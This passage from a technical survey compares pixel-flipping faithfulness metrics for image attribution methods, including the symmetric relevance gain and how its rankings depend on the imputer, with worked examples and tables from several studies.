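An experimenter can separate artefacts from lost evidence by removing something that should not matter and checking whether the output changes. Jain and colleagues did this with 21,634 photographs of people from MS-COCO, a dataset whose pictures can contain several labelled objects. They removed the people, except for any parts that overlapped another object's box, and compared the predictions for the other objects before and after. A vision transformer with dropped tokens kept these predictions more consistently than a ResNet-50 with blacked-out regions. The control is imperfect, because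 a person holding a racket is some evidence that the object is a racket, and the two networks differ in more than how they handle missing regions. But unlike random occlusion, it holds most of the relevant evidence constant.

Token dropping could also provide a target for R-OMS, at least in vision transformers. If dropping a region leaves a confidence of 0.5 and an imputer leaves 0.8, the imputer has probably restored or leaked some of the evidence. If the imputer leaves 0.2, it has probably added artefacts or evidence for another class. By this standard, the best argument for diffusion is that its curve lies close to the token-dropping curve, not that its score is the highest. This argument depends on how well token dropping removes evidence, and it doesn't automatically apply to a ResNet.

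Picard and colleagues instead measure information removal and distance from the training data separately, and find that existing fillings tend to improve one while worsening the other. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) keeps the random-order score but uses it to estimate the effect of out-of-distribution inputs, and judges a test by how far established attribution methods score from this score. An imputer that restored every pixel would do badly by this standard, because all methods would score the same as random selection. The standard's weakness is that it assumes the established methods are better than random, which a faithfulness test is supposed to check.

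## The symmetric relevance gain: using both removal orders

An experimenter can use R-OMS to find set-ups that are likely to agree on MIF, but it favours diffusion filling, which takes a lot of compute. Blücher and colleagues therefore proposed the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), a score intended to also work with imputers that need less compute. It combines the results of removing the features in both orders.

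### Gains over a random order

On both MIF and LIF, a random map scores R-OMS on average. Blücher and colleagues subtract this chance level, so that each map gets a gain for each removal order:

$$\text{MRG} = \text{R-OMS} - \text{MIF}, \qquad \text{LRG} = \text{LIF} - \text{R-OMS}$$

MRG is the gain when the most influential features are removed first, and LRG is the gain when the least influential are removed first. Higher is better for both. Within one set-up, the subtraction shifts every method's score by the same amount, so it never changes a ranking. The output is a probability, so MIF cannot fall below 0 and LIF cannot rise above 1. A good map can therefore raise MRG to at most R-OMS and LRG to at most 1 − R-OMS.

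These are only upper limits, and real attribution methods might fall too far below them for the limits to matter. To check, the researchers measured the average absolute difference between the methods' curves, over all pairs of methods, in each set-up. This spread correlated with R-OMS at 0.88 for MIF and −0.92 for LIF, so MIF separates the methods better when R-OMS is high, and LIF does so when it is low.

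The same idea partly explains the small comparison in which integrated gradients moved between first and last place. It came first on MIF with training-set filling, which has a low R-OMS, and on LIF with diffusion filling, which has a high one. In both cases this was the less favoured measure, and the favoured one ranked LRP first and saliency second. However, the two rankings with integrated gradients first matched each other, so random error is not an obvious explanation for them. Integrated gradients may have a real advantage under those conditions.

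### Adding the two gains

SRG is the sum of the gains:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{MRG} + \text{LRG} = \text{LIF} - \text{MIF}$$

R-OMS appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and an experimenter needs only two curves for each map and no random orders. SRG is the area between the two curves. A random map has an expected SRG of zero with any imputer. Reversing a map swaps its curves and changes the sign of its score.

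In the three-feature example, R-OMS was about 0.529, and each of the two explanations won on one measure.

| | Gain on MIF | Gain on LIF | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 (A, B, C) | 0.104 | 0.033 | 0.1375 |
| Explanation 2 (A, C, B) | 0.004 | 0.096 | 0.100 |

Explanation 1 has a higher SRG than Explanation 2 because its lead on MIF is larger than its deficit on LIF. None of the other four possible rankings scores higher. This result depends on giving the two removal orders equal weight. An experimenter looking for the smallest sufficient part of an image might have good reason to count the LIF gain twice, which would give 0.171 for Explanation 1 and 0.196 for Explanation 2.

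When MIF and LIF rank two methods differently, the SRG ranking matches that of the measure on which the methods differ more. Suppose that, at an R-OMS of 0.8, one method gains 0.50 on MIF and 0.05 on LIF, while another gains 0.30 and 0.07. LIF alone would put the second method ahead by 0.02, but SRG puts the first ahead, 0.55 to 0.37. At a low R-OMS, the methods would usually differ more on LIF, so the SRG ranking would usually match LIF's. The experimenter therefore doesn't have to decide in advance which measure to trust.

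### Nine important features among a thousand

In two versions of an extreme case, the gains swap values but their sum stays the same. An image has 1,000 features, and only nine of them matter to the network. In the first version, the network gives the image's class a probability of 1 if at least one of the nine is present. In the second, it does so only if all nine are present. In both versions, the probability is otherwise 0.

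In a random removal order, the nine key features divide the sequence into ten stretches of equal expected length. On average, the first key feature comes one-tenth of the way through the sequence and the last comes nine-tenths of the way through. R-OMS is therefore 0.1 when the network needs all nine features and 0.9 when any one of them is enough.

A perfect map ranks the nine key features first. If the network needs only one of them, MIF removal brings the output to 0 after nine steps, while LIF removal keeps it at 1 until the last step. If the network needs all nine, MIF removal brings the output to 0 at the first step, while LIF removal keeps it at 1 until only the key features are left.

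| What the network needs | R-OMS | Gain on MIF | Gain on LIF | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the nine | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.099 | 0.990 |
| All nine | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.891 | 0.990 |

On MIF alone, the same perfect map seems nine times better in one version than in the other, but its SRG is 0.99 in both. Blücher and colleagues describe this property by saying that the best possible SRG is always 1, whatever the random-order score. That value is an upper bound, and even a perfect map can score far below it. In the three-feature example, the best possible map scores only 0.1375, because each curve has two points between its fixed ends and the features share much of their evidence.

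The nine-feature example also favors SRG more than a comparison of real imputers would, because its two versions are mirror images. A set of visible features gives an output of 1 in one version exactly when hiding that set gives 0 in the other. SRG compares the output when a set is visible with the output when it is hidden, so every map, good or bad, gets the same score in both versions. A map that ranks eight key features first and the ninth last scores 0 in both. A random map also scores 0 on average, so an SRG of zero doesn't prove that a map contains no information.

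### What the subtraction leaves in place

The chance level cancels, but MIF and LIF are still computed on images filled in by an imputer. Although the ceiling does not depend on R-OMS, a method's score may still change with the imputer, and so may the order of two methods.

The two-pixel model used earlier, with the output $x_A + 2x_B$, is a counterexample. With black filling, the map that ranks B first has an SRG of 0.1 and the map that ranks A first has −0.1. With mid-grey filling, the map that ranks A first has 0.067 and the other has −0.067. Changing the fill therefore reverses the SRG ranking, just as it reversed the MIF and LIF rankings. Because the features in this model don't interact, each map's gains on MIF and LIF are equal, and combining them adds no information. SRG can resolve conflicts between removal orders, but not those that arise because a feature's contribution depends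 on whether it is measured relative to black or grey.

Blücher and colleagues say that SRG decouples pixel-flipping from the occlusion strategy. This is mathematically true of the chance level and the ceiling. For the rankings, it is an empirical claim that depends on which imputers are tested, and Picard and colleagues later found that the rankings still changed across ten imputers.

### Consistency across the 40 set-ups

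Blücher and colleagues tested the claim on the 40 set-ups that had produced 17 different rankings with MIF and 23 with LIF. SRG produced 7, which differed mostly in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom of the list, whereas MIF and LIF had disagreed about the leading methods.

They also compared the scores themselves. For LRP, the variance across the 40 set-ups was 0.0110 for the gain on MIF, 0.0128 for the gain on LIF and 0.0005 for SRG. SRG's variance is therefore 22 to 26 times smaller, although the preprint describes it as up to ten times more stable. The standard deviation, which is on the same scale as the scores, falls about fivefold, from roughly 0.11 to 0.02.

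The three variances also imply that LRP's two gains have a correlation of about −0.98. When a change of imputer, region count or network raised the gain on MIF, it lowered the gain on LIF by nearly the same amount. We would expect this if the set-up mainly shifts R-OMS up or down between two curves while the distance between them stays about the same. This is good evidence for the idea behind SRG, at least for LRP and these five imputers.

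The preprint's text gives variances only for LRP, but its plots also show the other methods' scores for each imputer. In these plots, the most frequent ranking is recognisable in the SRG scores with all five imputers. It is clear in the MIF gain only with cv2 and diffusion, and in the LIF gain only with the three simpler imputers. An experimenter can therefore average SRG over several set-ups without obscuring the ranking of the methods, but averaging either gain alone would be risky.

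As with R-OMS, agreement between set-ups does not prove that the ranking is correct. The SRG ranking matches those from the most informative one-sided tests, but SRG and these tests both rely on the assumption that a filled region is a fair substitute for a missing one.

These numbers come from the preprint. In the abstract of the journal version, Blücher and colleagues also claim consistent rankings for 40 occlusion strategies, but they give no counts or variances there.

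### The resulting ranking of methods

For their final comparison, Blücher and colleagues used the standard ResNet-50 with 25 superpixels and cv2 filling. They chose so few regions because they estimated the Shapley values from sampled subsets, and the estimates might not have converged with more regions.

| Method | SRG |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, cv2 imputer | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, mean imputer | 0.40 |
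| LRP | 0.35 |
| PredDiff, cv2 imputer | 0.33 |
| ArchAttribute, cv2 imputer | 0.25 |
| Saliency | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Input times gradient | 0.05 |

The researchers conclude that occlusion-based attributions are significantly more faithful than attributions computed pixel by pixel. The table supports this for Shapley values but not for occlusion-based methods as a group. LRP scores higher than PredDiff, and ArchAttribute only ties with saliency. LRP also needs just one backward pass. PredDiff needs the least computation of the occlusion methods, but that computation grows with the number of superpixels and includes a constant factor of about a hundred. For a large collection of images, LRP may be the more sensible choice even though Shapley values score higher.

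Saliency's small lead over integrated gradients surprised the researchers, because integrated gradients has the stronger theoretical justification. They suspect that averaging the gradient within a superpixel already gives a clear signal, and they report that this holds even with 5,000 small superpixels. Averaging each map over noisy copies of the image widened the gap, raising saliency from 0.25 to 0.30 and lowering integrated gradients from 0.23 to 0.12. However, they tested integrated gradients only with its default reference image of zeros, and another reference might have changed its rank.

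As a check, they ran a one-sided test with diffusion filling, the imputer that R-OMS recommends for MIF. LRP gained 0.21 over a random order, saliency 0.15, integrated gradients 0.10 and input times gradient 0.02. These four methods rank in the same order as in the SRG table, with a clearer difference between saliency and integrated gradients. The occlusion methods match the table less closely. ArchAttribute gained 0.19 and PredDiff 0.18, which reverses their order, though both used training-set filling this time instead of cv2.

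### Whether the test favours occlusion methods

A test that hides regions may favour attribution methods that also hide regions, such as RISE. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) argues that faithfulness metrics can themselves count as explanation methods, because they are also algorithms. On this view, a pixel-flipping score measures how closely one explanation method agrees with another. The paper's example is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no relation to the label but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. Pixel-flipping assigns importance to such a feature, so it assumes a definition of importance that does not require a relation to the label.

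Blücher and colleagues address a narrower form of the objection. They computed Shapley values with four imputers, leaving out diffusion because it takes too much compute, and tested each version with all four. The table shows how much SRG each version loses compared with the version that uses the same imputer as the test.

| Imputer in the test | Shapley: mean | Shapley: training set | Shapley: histogram | Shapley: cv2 |
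|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Training set | 0.065 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| Histogram | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.036 |
| cv2 | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0 |

A matching imputer helps, with two tiny exceptions. The training-set version did slightly better than the matching one in the histogram test, and it also did better by 0.0007 with cv2 filling when the gain was measured on MIF alone. These exceptions contradict only the preprint's statement that matching is always best.

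The losses are large enough to matter in the main benchmark. Shapley values with cv2 filling lead LRP by 0.12 in the cv2 test. With mean filling, the worst of the four, they lead by 0.05. The researchers cite this remaining lead in response to the objection, but up to 0.07 of the original lead comes from the match.

The one-sided test with diffusion filling weakens that answer. No version of the Shapley values matched the test's filling method. The gain was 0.22 for the training-set version, 0.21 for LRP and 0.20 for the mean version, so Shapley values no longer had a large advantage. The mismatch may not be the only reason, because this comparison differs from the main one in both the imputer and the use of a single removal order.

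Using a different imputer also leaves a deeper similarity in place. SRG compares the output for the top-ranked features with the output for the features outside that set. Shapley values also come from comparing outputs for different sets of visible features. If the features interact only in pairs, the connection is exact:

$$\text{SRG} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(n+1-2k)\,\phi_{(k)}$$

Here $\phi_{(k)}$ is the Shapley value of the feature that the map ranks in position $k$, computed with the test's imputer and on the same output scale. The weights fall steadily from positive in the top half of the ranking to negative in the bottom half, so sorting the features by their Shapley values gives the highest possible SRG. The formula works because a Shapley value splits the effect of each pair equally between its two members, and so does the difference between a set and its complement.

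With three features, the formula holds for any model, including one with a three-way interaction. SRG is then half the difference between the Shapley values of the first and last features. In the example, A and C have Shapley values of about 0.492 and 0.217, and half their difference is 0.1375, the SRG of Explanation 1. Explanation 1 scores best because it ranks the features by their Shapley values.

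A deep network has more complicated interactions, so sorting by Shapley value will not always be best for an ImageNet photograph. The benchmark also calculated Shapley values from the logarithm of the class probability but tested them on the probability itself. Still, the formula gives a reason to expect Shapley values to do well on SRG whatever their other merits. Their first place is therefore weaker evidence about faithfulness than the comparison of LRP, saliency and integrated gradients, none of which hides any part of the image.

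This similarity is defensible if a faithful explanation means one that predicts how the network responds when features are removed, since a method that measures those responses should then score best. The objection is stronger against the broader claim that Shapley values describe what the network relied on in a sense that doesn't depend on hiding superpixels.

### Earlier and later uses of both orders

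Researchers had compared the two removal orders long before SRG. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) tested flipping pixels from highest to lowest score, from lowest to highest, and in random order. The prediction score fell fastest when the highest-scoring pixels were flipped first. The paper then used only that order to compare heatmaps by the area under the prediction-score curve.

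Blücher and colleagues credit a closer precursor in a footnote. Samek and colleagues had discussed a similar two-sided measure in the appendix to their work on region perturbation, but later work did not adopt it. Blücher and colleagues' contribution is therefore mainly explaining why the two sides complement each other and testing the measure over 40 set-ups.

Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, arrived at nearly the same calculation from a different problem. A raw quality score doesn't tell a user whether a map is better than other possible maps for the same prediction. The usual solution is to subtract the score of a random map, but a single random map is a noisy reference and averaging over many takes time. They subtract the score of the inverse map instead, which ranks the same features in the opposite order:

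$$\text{QGE} = \Psi(e) - \Psi(e_{\text{inv}})$$

Here $e$ is the map, $e_{\text{inv}}$ is its inverse, $\Psi$ is any quality measure, and QGE stands for quality gap estimate. The version of pixel-flipping used by Eiras-Franco and colleagues keeps the highest-ranked features and replaces the others with zeros, which makes it a LIF score. Applied to the inverse map, it keeps the lowest-ranked features and becomes a MIF score. QGE is then LIF minus MIF, which equals SRG apart from a constant factor that comes from how they average the curve. SRG leaves the masking unchanged, although Eiras-Franco and colleagues describe the proposal by Blücher and colleagues as an improvement to the masking. Unlike SRG, QGE also works with other kinds of quality measure, such as those that compare a map with the location of an object.

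They first tested it on two small tabular datasets, where they could score every possible ranking of the features. One had 10 variables and therefore 3,628,800 rankings. QGE put 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original LIF score, giving a Kendall's $\tau$ (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) of 0.70. Subtracting random maps required more than six samples per ranking to do as well. For the other dataset, with 9 variables, $\tau$ was 0.74.

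This experiment treats the original LIF order as correct, which is almost the opposite of the reasoning behind SRG. Subtracting the exact random-order score would preserve the LIF order, since that score is the same for every map. QGE changes the order of 15% of the pairs because it adds information from the other removal order. Eiras-Franco and colleagues treat these changes as a drawback, but Blücher and colleagues combine the two measures in order to produce such changes.

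In another experiment, more relevant to SRG, they made small and large disturbances to the input or the network, and checked whether scores and rankings stayed the same after the small ones and changed after the large ones. A perfect measure scores 1. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, pixel-flipping scored 0.634 when they subtracted one random map and 0.849 when they subtracted the inverse. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the scores were 0.579 and 0.801. Most of the improvement came from the rankings, which changed more clearly after large disturbances.

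The benefit did not extend to every quality measure. Faithfulness Correlation gives variable results even when repeated on the same input. For this measure, using the inverse instead of one random map raised agreement with the original scores by less than 0.01. The reliability scores barely changed on localisation measures, and one fell from 0.594 to 0.568 on ImageNet.

For pixel-flipping, these results are independent evidence that a second removal order is a better reference than a single random one. They provide little evidence about whether this holds with a different imputer. The image experiments filled removed regions with zeros. Some of the tabular experiments used average values instead, but they measured agreement with the original LIF score under the same filling, not agreement between different fillings.

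## Tests of the symmetric measure with other imputers

Picard and colleagues computed SRG with ten imputers and found that its ranking of attribution methods still depended on the imputer. Their paper, dated June 2024 but not posted until December 2025, responds to the preprint by Blücher and colleagues. They discuss SRG in one appendix. The rest of the paper is about deletion and insertion, which are the same tests as MIF and LIF here because both use the same imputer.

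### MIF and LIF with eleven imputers

In the first experiment, Picard and colleagues computed MIF scores for more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept the maps the same and changed only the filling in the test. They used eleven fillings across the whole paper.

| Kind | Fillings |
|---|---|
| One colour | zero, dataset mean, dataset median, mean of the image itself, random colour |
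| Noise | uniform, normal |
| Shuffled pixels | across the whole image, within a small area |
| Scrambled waves | magnitudes, phases |

The imputer in the last row uses the Fourier transform to split an image into waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The imputer shuffles one of the two and keeps the other.

Only one of the eleven imputers on this list, the mean colour, is among the five that Blücher and colleagues tested. None of the eleven extends the surrounding pixels or generates new content, so the two studies mostly cover different kinds of imputer.

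The MIF ranking changed considerably from one filling to the next, but the LIF ranking changed much less in a larger experiment with 14,000 explanations. The contrast was less clear with a vision transformer, tested with nine fillings and 6,000 explanations. MIF was as unreliable as before, and LIF depended on the filling more than it had with the ResNet. Picard and colleagues suspect that the transformer's architecture and training are responsible.

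### Why LIF looks stable

A stable ranking can still be wrong, and Picard and colleagues argue that LIF is stable for a bad reason. An insertion test starts from an image that contains only filling, which is far from anything in the training data. The methods that do best bring the image back towards normal in the fewest steps, and these may be the same methods whatever the filling. This would fit Vandersmissen and Oramas's finding that maps with large connected areas do well on insertion.

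As evidence, they report that about 80% of the LIF score comes from out-of-distribution images, while most of the MIF score comes from images still close to the training data.

Part of that contrast would appear even if the network handled every filled image perfectly. Suppose only one fifth of an image matters, the output equals the visible share of that fifth, and a map ranks that fifth first. The MIF curve reaches zero when 20% of the image is gone, so the whole score comes from lightly filled images. The insertion curve climbs to 1 over the first 20% of the steps and stays there. It accumulates 80% of its area over the first 82% of the steps, as the images go from 100% to 18% filled. The better a map is, the more its LIF score depends on heavily filled images.

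Every MIF curve starts from the same intact image, which adds the same amount to each method's score. The methods differ only at later steps, where more of the image is filled, so the size of the area at each step doesn't show how much that step affects the ranking. MIF therefore relies on unusual images more than the 80% figure suggests.

### Removing information without leaving the training data

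Picard and colleagues want an imputer to remove information while keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. They use the network to measure each property.

For the first, they track the "energy" of the logits as the filling replaces more of the image. Evidence for a class produces large logits, so a fall means that information has been lost. This measure is imperfect because subtracting the same constant from every logit lowers them all without changing the class probabilities.

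For the second, they use the distance to the nearest training image. They measure it between the network's internal features, not pixels, because an image that looks odd to a person may still resemble the training data to the network, or the reverse.

None of the existing fillings did well at both removing information and keeping the images close to the training data. Those that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest from that data. Some conflict between the two goals is expected with ImageNet. Every training photograph shows an object from one of the classes, so an image without evidence for any class is unusual.

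### SRG recomputed

For the SRG appendix, Picard and colleagues calculated the difference between the LIF and MIF scores of the 14,000 ResNet explanations, which covered 12 attribution methods and 10 fillings. They say this difference is as unstable as deletion and insertion.

The evidence for this is a plot of the rankings. The paper gives no rank correlations or count of distinct rankings, so its result is hard to compare with the 7 rankings that Blücher and colleagues found across 40 set-ups. The wording is also ambiguous, because the same paper finds insertion much more stable than deletion, so SRG's stability could match only one of them.

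Several differences between the studies would make the later rankings look less stable even if SRG worked equally well in both. The later study compared twelve methods, which form 66 pairs that can change places, while the seven entries in the earlier study form 21. Blücher and colleagues averaged each map within superpixels, which smooths out noise, whereas Picard and colleagues ranked pixels. The later paper's definitions also use the logit instead of the probability. Logits have no upper limit, so the argument that the best possible SRG is always 1 no longer applies.

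Picard and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's lack of imputers that remove much information. According to their trade-off, its five imputers would keep images close to the training data but also preserve their content. This is plausible for cv2 and diffusion filling, but less so for the other three. Both studies used the mean colour, and pieces of random training images quickly lowered the network's confidence in the original class. Such pieces may still count as weak removal on the later paper's measure, because they add evidence for other classes and so keep the logits high. A direct test, which the appendix doesn't include, would split the imputers into strong and weak removers and check whether SRG is stable within the weak group.

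### What the linear model proves

The paper also argues that the instability is fundamental because it occurs in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The conclusion is correct, but one of the two propositions supporting it is wrong.

The first proposition covers a linear model whose removed pixels are filled with zeros. Removing pixel $i$ then lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, the weight times the pixel value, so MIF is lowest when pixels are removed in decreasing order of this product. Input times gradient, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients with a black reference all produce this order, so all four are optimal. The printed proof drops a minus sign, but the result holds.

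In the second proposition, the experimenter adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel. The noise averages ½, so "removing" pixel $i$ raises the output by $w_i/2$ on average. Saliency and SmoothGrad rank pixels by weight, so removing the top-ranked pixels first raises the output as early as possible and gives the highest MIF. Picard and colleagues wrongly conclude that these methods now give the lowest MIF.

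The two-pixel model with output $x_A + 2x_B$ makes the error visible. The intact image scores 2.1.

| Order | Average output at each step | MIF (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2.1, 2.6, 3.6 | 2.767 |
| B, A (saliency's order) | 2.1, 3.1, 3.6 | 2.933 |

The proposition would hold if the noise were between −1 and 0, because such noise lowers the output by $w_i/2$ on average. If the noise averaged zero, every order would have the same expected score.

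The proposition also describes adding noise to a pixel, whereas the experiments replace the pixel with uniform noise. In a linear model, replacing a pixel with noise that averages ½ has the same expected effect as filling it with mid-grey. The best order then follows $w_i(x_i - ½)$, which differs from the orders given by saliency and by input times gradient.

The broader claim survives these corrections, because zeros, added noise and replaced noise each have a different best order.

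### Why SRG must change with the imputer

SRG cannot remove this dependence. In an additive model, MIF and LIF have the fixed sum $v(N) + v(\emptyset)$, so

$$\text{SRG} = \text{LIF} - \text{MIF} = v(N) + v(\emptyset) - 2\,\text{MIF}$$

The first two terms are the same for every map, so SRG ranks maps exactly as MIF does. If a new filling reverses the MIF ranking, it also reverses the SRG ranking, as the change from black to grey did in the two-pixel model.

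Such reversals don't require an unusual image. Suppose the experimenter fills every removed pixel with the same value $b$. Pixel $i$ then contributes $w_i(x_i - b)$, and two pixels with different weights contribute equally when

$$b = \frac{w_i x_i - w_j x_j}{w_i - w_j}$$

One pixel in the pair matters more when the fill brightness is below this value, and the other matters more when it is above. For some pairs, the value lies outside the permitted brightness range, so no permitted fill reverses their order. An image with thousands of pixels will usually contain many pairs whose order can be reversed.

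A measure that gave the same ranking with every imputer would therefore be wrong for some of them. SRG can change with the imputer without having failed. It fails if the change comes from artefacts, such as a network's reaction to the look of noise, rather than from a real change in what the features contribute. A plot of rankings cannot show which of these caused the change.

### An image with zero features

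Picard and colleagues propose an imputer whose filling is an image in which the network under test detects nothing. They argue that black or grey looks empty to people, but that a network may have learned to associate it with something.

They search for such an image by feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image until the activity inside a network meets a chosen target. The target here is zero activity in the penultimate layer, the one that feeds the final class scores:

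$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\|^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to its penultimate layer, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into an image, $r$ contains the magnitudes of the waves and $\varphi$ their phases. The search keeps the magnitudes at their dataset average and changes only the phases, which makes the image look more natural. If the search succeeds, only the constants in the final layer affect the class scores.

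The experimenter makes one such image for each network and uses it for every photograph. This prevents the failure in the husky example, where diffusion filling restored the snow that the test had removed. It also means that two networks cannot share a filling. The images Picard and colleagues produced for nine ImageNet models looked very different from one another.

In the paper's tests, the new filling lowered the logits more efficiently than existing fillings while staying closer to the training data. Part of this success follows from the method, because both measures depend on the size of the penultimate features, which the filling minimises. The logits are computed from these features, so setting them to zero leaves only the constants. The paper also notes that the distance from an image with zero features to the training data is at most the size of the smallest training feature vector.

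The search also covers only the fully filled image, while most images in a pixel-flipping test are partly filled. The border between a piece of the zero-feature image and a piece of a photograph may still activate the network. Picard and colleagues acknowledge a separate weakness, that the search is not guaranteed to find the best image.

The paper doesn't report how the attribution methods rank with the new filling, or whether SRG becomes more consistent when this filling replaces one of the others. The proposed imputer is better by two reasonable criteria, but it hasn't yet been shown to resolve contradictory rankings.

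### What can be said for SRG

Some of the eleven fillings may be less relevant to judging SRG than others. Few researchers would use scrambled phases to replace a removed object, and by the same paper's distance measure, some fillings are much further from the training data than others. If SRG is consistent across natural-looking fillings, its instability under noise may matter little. However, restricting the test to those fillings would exclude black and the mean colour, which are among the most common choices in published work, and natural-looking fillings can restore the evidence that was removed.

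Schinagl and colleagues tested attribution methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and reported separate scores for three ordinary fillings: black, the mean colour and a blurred copy of the photograph. Their difference between insertion and deletion is the same quantity as SRG, though they didn't use that name. The scores below are for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. AHA is the network they trained to produce attribution maps, and the refined version adjusts itself for a few steps on each test image.

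| Method | LIF: black | LIF: mean | LIF: blur | SRG: black | SRG: mean | SRG: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, refined | 0.5684 | 0.6237 | 0.6315 | 0.4464 | 0.4498 | 0.4547 |
| AHA | 0.5567 | 0.6060 | 0.6105 | 0.4251 | 0.4116 | 0.4142 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5948 | 0.6612 | 0.6242 | 0.3574 | 0.3536 | 0.3449 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.5677 | 0.6291 | 0.6054 | 0.2845 | 0.2844 | 0.2855 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.5587 | 0.6255 | 0.5830 | 0.2657 | 0.2557 | 0.2437 |
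| Score-CAM | 0.5154 | 0.5748 | 0.5372 | 0.1750 | 0.1653 | 0.1536 |

LIF gives a different ranking with each filling. The refined AHA is second with black, fourth with the mean colour and first with blur. SRG gives the same ranking with all three fillings.

MIF is also stable, so the stability of SRG comes from its MIF half, where the methods differ more. In the ResNet experiments by Picard and colleagues, LIF was the stable half. An experimenter who had to choose one removal order in advance could therefore have chosen the wrong one in either study. With SRG, the experimenter doesn't have to choose an order but must still choose an imputer.

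Two vision transformers gave similar results. On ViT-B/16, SRG ranked ten entries in the same order with all three fillings. On ViT-B/32, which cuts the image into larger patches, nine of the ten kept their relative order, but AHA without refinement came fourth with black, third with the mean colour and second with blur. All three fillings are fairly plain, unlike the noise and scrambled images in the other study, so these results support SRG for common set-ups without contradicting its instability elsewhere.

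### One imputer and 300 pipelines

Some researchers have chosen to test with a single imputer because SRG is consistent. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, used SRG to compare more than 300 versions of occlusion-based explanation. Earlier studies had usually compared complete methods, such as LIME and RISE, which didn't show which part of a method made it better. Pihlgren and Främling separated the methods into parts and recombined them.

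The pipelines differed in how they divided the image into about 49 regions, which and how many combinations of regions they hid, and how they turned the outputs into scores. They could give each region a single score or let the scores fade smoothly between neighbouring regions, so that every pixel had its own value. The experiment covered AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and took close to a billion model runs.

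The table gives SRG as a percentage, averaged over the remaining choices. PDA scores a region by the average fall in output when that region is hidden.

| Regions | Scores | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | one per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Square grid | one per pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | one per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
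| SLIC | one per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Moving from a grid to SLIC regions raised LIME's score by 2.4 points when each region had one attribution value. In any row, the four ways of calculating attributions differ by at most 1.3 points. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the calculation, which papers usually present as the main innovation, has little effect compared with segmentation and smoothing.

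That result is an average, and it has exceptions. With only 50 random combinations of hidden regions, RISE and PDA scored 16.0, while LIME and SHAP scored 6.8. With several thousand combinations, the gap nearly disappeared. In some cases, the choice of combinations mattered more than segmentation. SHAP scored 24.0 with several thousand random combinations but only 18.8 with a scheme modelled on its usual one, which starts by hiding or showing very few regions.

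All these SRG scores come from tests that filled removed pixels with the image's own mean colour. The pipelines had produced their maps with the mean colour of the training set, a similar flat filling, so the test probably suited all of them. Smoothing may also have improved scores without adding any information about the network. Rescoring a few dozen pipelines with another imputer would have shown whether segmentation still mattered more than the calculation. Pihlgren and Främling instead relied on the report that SRG is more reliable than LIF or MIF when the filling changes.

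### Reporting in 2026

Papers from 2026 don't follow a common standard. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, repeated their comparison with a second imputer and reached a different conclusion. They introduced an attribution method for VMamba, an image network that scans a picture in four directions and carries information from one position to the next. They compared it mainly with MambaLRP, a version of LRP for such networks. They tested both methods on 1,000 images not used to tune either one, and subtracted the MIF area from the LIF area to get SRG on the logit scale.

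With mean-colour filling, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller of two networks, and 3.81 and 3.72 on the larger. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither difference was with blur. MambaLIFT met the criteria that Kakati and Puhan had set in advance for being no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller network and equivalent to it on the larger. Random maps scored about 0.01 with mean-colour filling, close to the expected zero.

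The tuning may explain part of the difference. Kakati and Puhan chose both methods' settings by their scores with mean-colour filling, so blur was the only filling that neither had been tuned for. They also tried three kinds of reference image for MambaLIFT. On the tuning images, MambaLIFT's best score was 3.83 with a mean-colour reference and 4.10 with noise references, while MambaLRP reached 3.85. MambaLIFT's lead there therefore depended on the choice of reference.

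The score of integrated gradients depended even more strongly on its reference. On the smaller network, it was 0.42 with a mean-colour reference and 2.54 with noise references, although the test filled pixels with the mean colour. Matching the reference to the imputer was therefore not the best choice here, though it is in a linear model.

Schinagl and colleagues report the average over their three fillings in the main tables and the separate results in an appendix. AHA ranks third on ViT-B/32 by the average, but it ranks third with only one of the three fillings. Readers need the separate results to tell whether a ranking depends on the filling.

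They also compared AHA with a method called MDA under MDA's own test protocol, which uses blur for insertion and black for deletion. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores is then no longer SRG, because a random order scores higher with one filling than with the other, and a random map therefore doesn't average zero. On the 5,000 images, MDA scored 0.624 and TIS, a method that removes groups of tokens from a transformer, scored 0.565. When Schinagl and colleagues used ROAD on the same images, with one noisy interpolation for both removal orders, TIS scored 0.543 and MDA scored 0.498. MDA searches for the removal order that does best on deletion and insertion for each image, which may help it most in the test it was designed around.

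Other work still uses a single removal order. In the flood-detection study from the same year, Schlegel and Hänsch tested only the order that removes the highest-ranked regions first, so their results don't show whether the maps would have ranked the same way on LIF.

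## Other ways to separate attribution quality from removal artefacts

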